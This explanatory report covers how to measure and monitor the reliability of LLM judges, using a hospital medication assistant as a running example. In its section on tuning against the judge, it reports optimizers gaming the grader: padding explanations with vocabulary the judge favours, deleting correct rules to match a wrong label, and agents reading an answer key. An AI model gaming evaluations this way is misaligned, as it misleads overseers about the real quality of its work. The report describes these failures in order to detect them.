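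*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J = 0.09) but did better on Qwen's (J = 0.38). Its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen, and the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared labels widened that gap to 33.0 points (95% interval 19 to 49).

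Using separate labels for each model removed the false confidence, but the estimates were still unreliable. Rogan–Gladen gave a difference of almost zero, with an interval from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, by 14.9 points, but its interval of 6 to 24 points just missed the true value. Fiedler concludes that no estimate from such a poor judge deserves much trust.

Fiedler recommends calculating J separately for each system and not sharing labels if the values clearly differ. In small samples, this check can miss a real difference. If the pharmacist labelled 50 answers from each version of the assistant, the estimated difference in J would have a margin of error of about 0.32, which is larger than the true difference of 0.26 in the example. Sharing labels can also mislead when the values do not clearly differ. On Fiedler's mathematics questions, the two models were practically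 tied and their values of J did not clearly differ, but Rogan–Gladen with shared labels still put Gemma significantly behind.

The hospital should therefore label outputs from both versions and use PPI or PPI++ on each. With 50 labels per version, ordinary PPI would give a difference of about +5 points, with a margin of 14 points. That doesn't establish which version is better, but it would keep the hospital from confidently choosing the worse one.

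Removing a suspected bias, such as a preference for long answers, is not a safe substitute for labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that correcting for length made it harder to find the best summaries in a collection where people also scored longer summaries higher.

### Using limits on the judge's error rates

If labels are scarce, the hospital can use limits on the judge's error rates instead of single estimates. The 100 labels suggest that sensitivity is roughly between 90% and 96% and specificity between 50% and 69%, where each interval has a 75% probability of containing the true value. If the hospital knew only these limits, a raw pass rate of 80% would be consistent with any true pass rate from 65% to 83%.

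*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines such limits with the labels. Its method searches within the limits for the true rate, sensitivity and specificity that best fit both the labels and the judge's grades. The limits prevent a few unusual labels from producing implausible estimates of the judge's error rates. On data about toxic comments and unsafe model outputs, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A 9% reduction makes a typical error only about 5% smaller. Dividing the answers into groups by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%.

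Wrong limits introduce some bias, which more data does not remove if the limits stay fixed. For a system that rarely fails, the most harmful mistake is a wrong limit on how often the judge rejects good answers, because nearly all the answers are good. Limits derived from the labels become narrower as labels accumulate, but Shen and colleagues have no theoretical guarantee for using the same labels twice. The method makes most sense for a team that has few labels and can accept a small bias.

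### Deciding whether a system is good enough

Sometimes the hospital needs a decision more than an estimate. Suppose it will offer the assistant to every ward only if at least 90% of its answers are acceptable, and it wants at most a 5% chance of approving one that falls short. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this:

1. Convert the requirement to the judge's scale. An assistant at exactly 90% would have a raw pass rate of 0.90 × 0.943 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 88.9%.
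2. Add a safety margin for chance variation in the judge's grades and for uncertainty about its sensitivity and specificity. With the hospital's numbers, this is 1.645 × 0.027, or 4.5 points.
3. Approve the assistant only if its raw pass rate exceeds the total, 93.4%.

Even a perfect assistant would score only about 94.3% with this judge. An assistant would need a true pass rate of about 98% to have an even chance of approval, compared with about 95% if the hospital used only the pharmacist's 100 labels. Using the judge again leads to worse decisions, this time because the hospital rejects good assistants.

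Most of the safety margin comes from not knowing the judge's error rates exactly. If the hospital knew them, an assistant at 92% would have an even chance of approval. Feng and colleagues found a similar gap in their experiments, where a test with known error rates usually approved the most good systems, followed by tests that used PPI and then their own test. They defend their approach because it shows what kind of judge a team needs. In the calculation above, for example, uncertainty about sensitivity contributes much more to the safety margin than uncertainty about specificity.

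The 5% limit on false approvals is approximate and becomes more accurate as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues warn that it may not hold when failures are rare or the labelled sample is extremely small. The limit also applies only to answers like those in the sample.

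## Handling doubtful verdicts and changes after deployment

The hospital can use the pharmacist's labels to correct the assistant's pass rate to about 71%, but the correction does not identify the bad answers, which probably include about 15% of the 1,600 that the judge passed. To rely on individual verdicts, the hospital has to know when the judge is likely to be wrong. It also has to notice when the judge, the assistant or the questions change, because the error rates measured in the sample may then no longer apply.

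### Letting the judge decide only when it is confident

In selective judging, a verdict counts only if the judge's confidence exceeds a threshold, and an expert decides the other cases. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, choose the threshold so that the accepted verdicts agree with people at a rate fixed in advance. In the hospital, this would work as follows:

1. The hospital sets a target, say 90% agreement with the pharmacist, and decides how sure it wants to be of reaching it, say 90%.
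2. The judge grades the 100 labelled answers and gives a confidence for each verdict.
3. Starting with a high threshold, software counts the verdicts above it and the number of wrong ones among them.
4. From these two numbers, software calculates an upper limit for the true error rate.
5. It lowers the threshold in small steps and stops before the upper limit exceeds 10%.

Suppose 60 verdicts lie above some threshold and 2 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 3.3% and its upper limit is 8.6%, so the threshold is acceptable. With 3 wrong verdicts, the upper limit would be 10.8% and the hospital would need a higher threshold. A sample of 100 answers is also too small to support a target of 98% agreement, because the upper limit would be 2.3% even if the judge made no mistakes.

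Jung and colleagues tested the method on comparisons of two texts, using 500 labels and a series of older models as judges, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4 Turbo. For summaries, with a target of 90%, the judges decided 55.7% of the comparisons and reached the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits. For chatbot answers, with a target of 85%, they decided 63.2% and reached the target in 91.0% of the splits. When the researchers used GPT-4 Turbo alone and set the threshold by the observed error rate instead of its upper limit, they reached the targets only about half the time.

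The method works with almost any measure of confidence, but a poor measure leaves more cases for the expert. A model's own probability for its verdict tends to be too high. Jung and colleagues instead prompted the judge five times, each time with examples labelled by a different person, and averaged the probabilities. For GPT-4 Turbo on one dataset, this reduced the average gap between confidence and agreement from 0.217 to 0.095. Random labels on the same examples reduced it to 0.113, so most of the benefit seems to come from averaging over several prompts rather than from the people's labels.

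People also agreed with one another less often on the comparisons that the judges left undecided (81.5%) than on the others (90.2%). Some answers that reach the pharmacist will therefore have no clear label. A judge can also be confident and wrong, especially where a protocol departs from common practice, so the hospital should still check some confident verdicts.

### Prediction sets and what their width means

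A conformal prediction set is a range of scores that contains the human score with a chosen probability. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, built such sets for four judges that rated 240 news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They used half of the summaries to find how far from the judge's score they had to go to include at least 90% of the human scores. For each remaining summary, the set contains every score within that distance of the judge's. If the distance is 1, a score of 3 gives the set {2, 3, 4} and a score of 5 gives {4, 5}.

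The sets contained the human score at least as often as guaranteed, but many were too wide to be useful. For fluency, they included an average of 4.9 of the five possible scores. Across 1,918 scores, set width had a rank correlation of 0.576 with the judge's actual error. Gupta and Kumar conclude that width shows which verdicts to distrust. They suggest accepting a score if its set has at most two values and asking a person if it has all five.

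The correlation is much weaker within each criterion: 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance. This is because every summary gets the same distance for a given judge and criterion, so the width varies only where a set reaches the end of the scale. The pooled correlation must therefore come largely from differences between criteria and between judges. Different judges did tend to give wide sets to the same summaries. Gupta and Kumar attribute this to the difficulty of the texts, but judges that give similar scores will also produce similar widths. In this simple form, the method is better at showing which criteria a judge handles badly than at finding individual errors.

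This method would not help the hospital with pass-or-fail verdicts. The judge agreed with the pharmacist on 84 of 100 answers, so the gap between their verdicts is 0 for 84 answers and 1 for the other 16. A 90% guarantee requires using the 91st smallest gap, which is 1, so every set would contain both "pass" and "fail". The hospital would need a graded measure of confidence, as in selective judging.

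Both methods assume that new answers resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested this by choosing thresholds on some chatbots' outputs and applying them to others', and the judges still met their targets in over 90% of the splits. But all the questions came from the same website. If a new children's ward starts using the assistant, both the questions and the mistakes may change. Conformal guarantees are also averages over all answers, so the sets can contain the right score 95% of the time for routine questions but only half the time for questions about children's doses.

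### When the expert has too little time

If the judge leaves 15% of the 2,000 answers undecided, the pharmacist has 300 to read. That would take 30 hours, and the pharmacist has already used the ten hours available to label the first 100 answers. At the rates in Jung and colleagues' experiments, the judge would leave between 736 and 886 answers undecided. A good judge that can see the protocol may leave far fewer.

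The pharmacist can estimate the pass rate without reading all 300 doubtful answers. Suppose the judge confidently passes 1,300 answers and fails 400, and the pharmacist reads a random 50 of the doubtful ones and accepts 30. About 180 of the 300 are then acceptable, and the overall rate is (1,300 + 180) ÷ 2,000 = 74%. Sampling the doubtful answers adds only about 2 percentage points of uncertainty, but the hospital still has to correct for mistakes among the confident verdicts.

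If every verdict matters, the hospital has a harder choice. It can accept a lower agreement target, which leaves fewer cases for the pharmacist but lets more wrong verdicts through. It can find another ten hours to grade the 100 doubtful answers that could do the most harm, such as those about children's doses, and report the other 200 as ungraded. In live use, the assistant can withhold a doubtful answer and show the nurse the protocol or the pharmacy's telephone number. This needs no expert grading, but nurses would get no answer to about one question in seven. Withholding seems the best choice for questions about doses, where a wrong answer is much worse than having to make a telephone call.

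The hospital can also hold back every answer the judge fails, without asking the pharmacist, and apply the confidence threshold only to passes. In the sample, the judge failed only 4 of the 70 acceptable answers, so nurses would lose few good ones.

### Repairing the judge

A better judge leaves fewer doubtful verdicts, and the safest improvement is probably to have ordinary software check whatever facts it can. In the pilot for *EvidenceAgentBench*, a test of AI agents that search the medical literature, Gumus (2026) found that the judge missed invented citations and reported real ones as invented. Gumus replaced that part of the judge with a program that compares the cited identifiers with those the agent retrieved. But programs apply their rules literally. In the main runs, the program flagged ten answers, and the large penalty made all ten fail, although eight of them were flagged only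 for a mistyped version of a real identifier.

A model can also write the checking programs. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote three short programs per search topic to grade documents for relevance. On three collections, the programs agreed with trained assessors about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, at a one-time cost of 17 to 49 cents per topic. The programs mostly search for words, numbers and dates, so they are better suited to checking infusion rates than advice on managing an interaction.

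Another common fix is to have the judge assess one criterion per call. Gumus does this, and Google Research also splits broad questions about health answers into narrow ones. Neither source isolates how much accuracy this adds, but it does make faulty criteria easier to find. When Gumus gave the judge empty answers, the judge reported a refusal in 14 of 30 cases because the criterion did not distinguish an empty answer from a refusal. Rewording the criterion solved the problem.

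Having a judge write its reasons before its score may help more than rewriting its rubric. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, tried to bring a judge of code quality closer to reference scores for 54 software directories. Over four rounds of changes to the instructions, exact agreement fell as low as 42.6% and never rose above the original 46.3%. Putting the reasons first then raised it from 42.6% to 51.9%. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the gain was only five directories and a model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54.

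Examples labelled by people improved accuracy modestly in Jung and colleagues' experiments, by 1.0 and 2.8 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo on two datasets and by 3.5 to 6.6 points for two weaker judges. Averaging over possible scores, as described earlier, mainly makes a judge more consistent. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that it reduced contradictions between a judge's scores and its direct comparisons from 23.3% to 14.9% of pairs.

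Any repair can also make the judge worse on cases it used to grade correctly, as *PromptOps* (2026) warns. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, saw this in an application rather than a judge. Adding general rules to the prompt reduced the answers that passed checks on content and citations from 26 to 9 out of 30. This is another reason to test a repaired judge on fresh labels. Wahi's judge agreed exactly with the reference on 80% of the 15 directories used for tuning but, by implication, on only about 41% of the other 39. The labels for the two groups came from different sources, which may explain part of that gap.

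### Changes of judge

A validated judge can become unreliable when its provider updates the model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of successive versions on student essays. Strictness changed in all five pairs, and agreement with human graders clearly changed in four. A newer version is not always a better judge, since agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 but then fell by a larger amount from 4.5 to 4.6.

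Updating a judge model can damage its scoring without the average score revealing it. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score research proposals. After the update from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, 93% of the scores had the same value, and when they picked the top 30% of proposals, 59% of the selection changed. The new version still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone who read only the comments would not have noticed the problem. The same update did not make scores cluster this way on code reviews. A judge therefore needs a new test on the hospital's own answers, even if it did well elsewhere.

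Switching to a different judge model can change scores just as much. Gumus cites a report by WellnessBench's developers that replacing the judge in their test of health conversations with adolescents moved pass rates by 9 to 22 percentage points for three of four models. In Gumus's own study, a second judge agreed with the first on 94% of decisions in the main condition, but its scores separated three pairs of agents that had been too close to rank. Most of the difference came from a single penalty for citing irrelevant sources.

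Running an open model locally prevents silent updates to the model itself, but other software can still change. During Gumus's study, the program that ran the models updated itself and changed a default setting for randomness.

### New protocols and new questions

The judge can also become unreliable when the pharmacy revises a protocol and the judge still has the old copy. The hospital should update the judge's copy and the assistant's at the same time, and retire any reference answers that depend on the old text.

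New kinds of question are harder to notice. *PromptOps* uses the term "judge drift" for when a judge agrees less with people because the cases have changed, even if the judge has not. In the earlier example, more questions about children lowered the judge's specificity from 0.60 to 0.45. The hospital can compare each month's topics with those in the labelled sample and have the pharmacist label answers on any topic that has become much more common.

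### Tuning the assistant against the judge

Developers naturally keep changes that raise the judge's score. If they do this often enough, or let software do it, they also select changes that exploit the judge's mistakes. Suppose a new prompt makes the assistant cite a protocol in every answer, and the judge then catches only 30% of bad answers instead of 60%. At a true pass rate of 70%, the raw pass rate rises from 78% to

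0.70 × 0.943 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.87

although the answers are no better. Corrections based on old labels would not remove the increase.

Wahi describes several such failures in systems that improved their own prompts for contract review and code assessment. In one, the optimizer added vocabulary that the judge scored highly to every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent found defects no more accurately than before. In another, faulty software had labelled a contract without required tax clauses as compliant, and the optimizer deleted the correct tax rules from the agent's prompt to match the wrong label. In a third, agents with access to stored files read the answer key and passed 47 of 47 cases. Without that access, the pass rate was 68.1%. This is one engineer's account of test suites with at most 100 cases, so it is better evidence that these failures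 can happen than of how often they do.

Wahi recommends keeping a fixed set of cases away from the optimizer. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for tuning and by 10.5 on the 19 held back, which suggests that the prompt was not merely fitted to the tuning cases. However, the same kind of judge graded both sets, so wording that wrongly earns a pass would raise both scores equally, and only expert labels on new outputs would reveal the problem. Wahi also plants cases that no agent can pass without cheating, so that a perfect score indicates a leaked answer key.

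### A routine for checking the judge again

The hospital can keep about 50 answers, each with the pharmacist's label and the protocol passages that applied to it, and have the current judge regrade some of them every week. Because these control items never change, a change in their grades must come from the judge. If the live pass rate falls while the control grades stay the same, the cause is more likely to be a change in the assistant or the questions.

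In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested this idea with two real changes to the judge. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the control items revealed the change in all 60 runs. When Li made the judge's prompt stricter, which also lowered the live scores, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

Frequent checks need a statistical test designed for repeated use. Li found that an ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated after every new item, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative is to place imaginary bets that the judge has changed. The stake starts at 1 and grows when grades move away from their earlier average in the suspected direction. If the judge has not changed, the bets make no profit on average, however they are placed, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The hospital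 can therefore check as often as it likes and raise the alarm at 20. It needs a higher limit to watch for several kinds of change at once.

Control items cannot reveal new kinds of question, so the pharmacist should also label 20 randomly chosen new answers each month, which takes two hours. Eight or more disagreements in a month would suggest that agreement has fallen below 84%. If agreement is still 84%, this will happen by chance in about 1% of months, or at least once in about 10% of years. If agreement has fallen to 60%, this rule will detect the drop in the first month 58% of the time and within two months 83% of the time. It would usually miss a small decline, so the hospital should also combine the labels from several months.

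The same pharmacist should label the answers where possible. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, found that two people who reviewed the same batches of interviews conducted by an AI agent differed by 0.79 standard deviations. They also found that a change of reviewers hid part of an improvement. If a colleague takes over, both pharmacists should label one month's sample.

Before changing the judge, the hospital should run both versions on the 100 labelled answers and on a few hundred recent ones. It should run the old version twice, to learn how many verdicts change by chance. Zhang and Yang propose three responses, based on about 200 test calls:

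- If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, do not use it.
- If it orders the answers differently, regrade earlier answers before comparing them with new ones.
- If it is only stricter or more lenient throughout, adjust the scores.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, the hospital can calculate the new sensitivity and specificity from the existing labels, without using the pharmacist's time. Commey recommends recording the model and prompt versions with every evaluation so later readers can tell which scores are comparable.

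The hospital should decide before launch when to withdraw a score. The limits below are examples.

| Check | Withdraw the score if |
|---|---|
| Every grading run: count missing and identical verdicts | More than 1% are missing, or all verdicts are the same |
| Every week: regrade control items | The stake reaches its limit |
| Every month: label 20 new answers | The judge and the pharmacist disagree on eight or more |
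| Every month: compare topics with the labelled sample | A topic with no labels exceeds 10% of questions |
| After a protocol revision: update passages and references | The judge or the assistant still uses the old text (for that topic only) |
| At a change of judge: run both versions | Nobody has compared them on labelled answers |
| After tuning the assistant: label a fresh sample | The judge's score rises but the pharmacist's does not |
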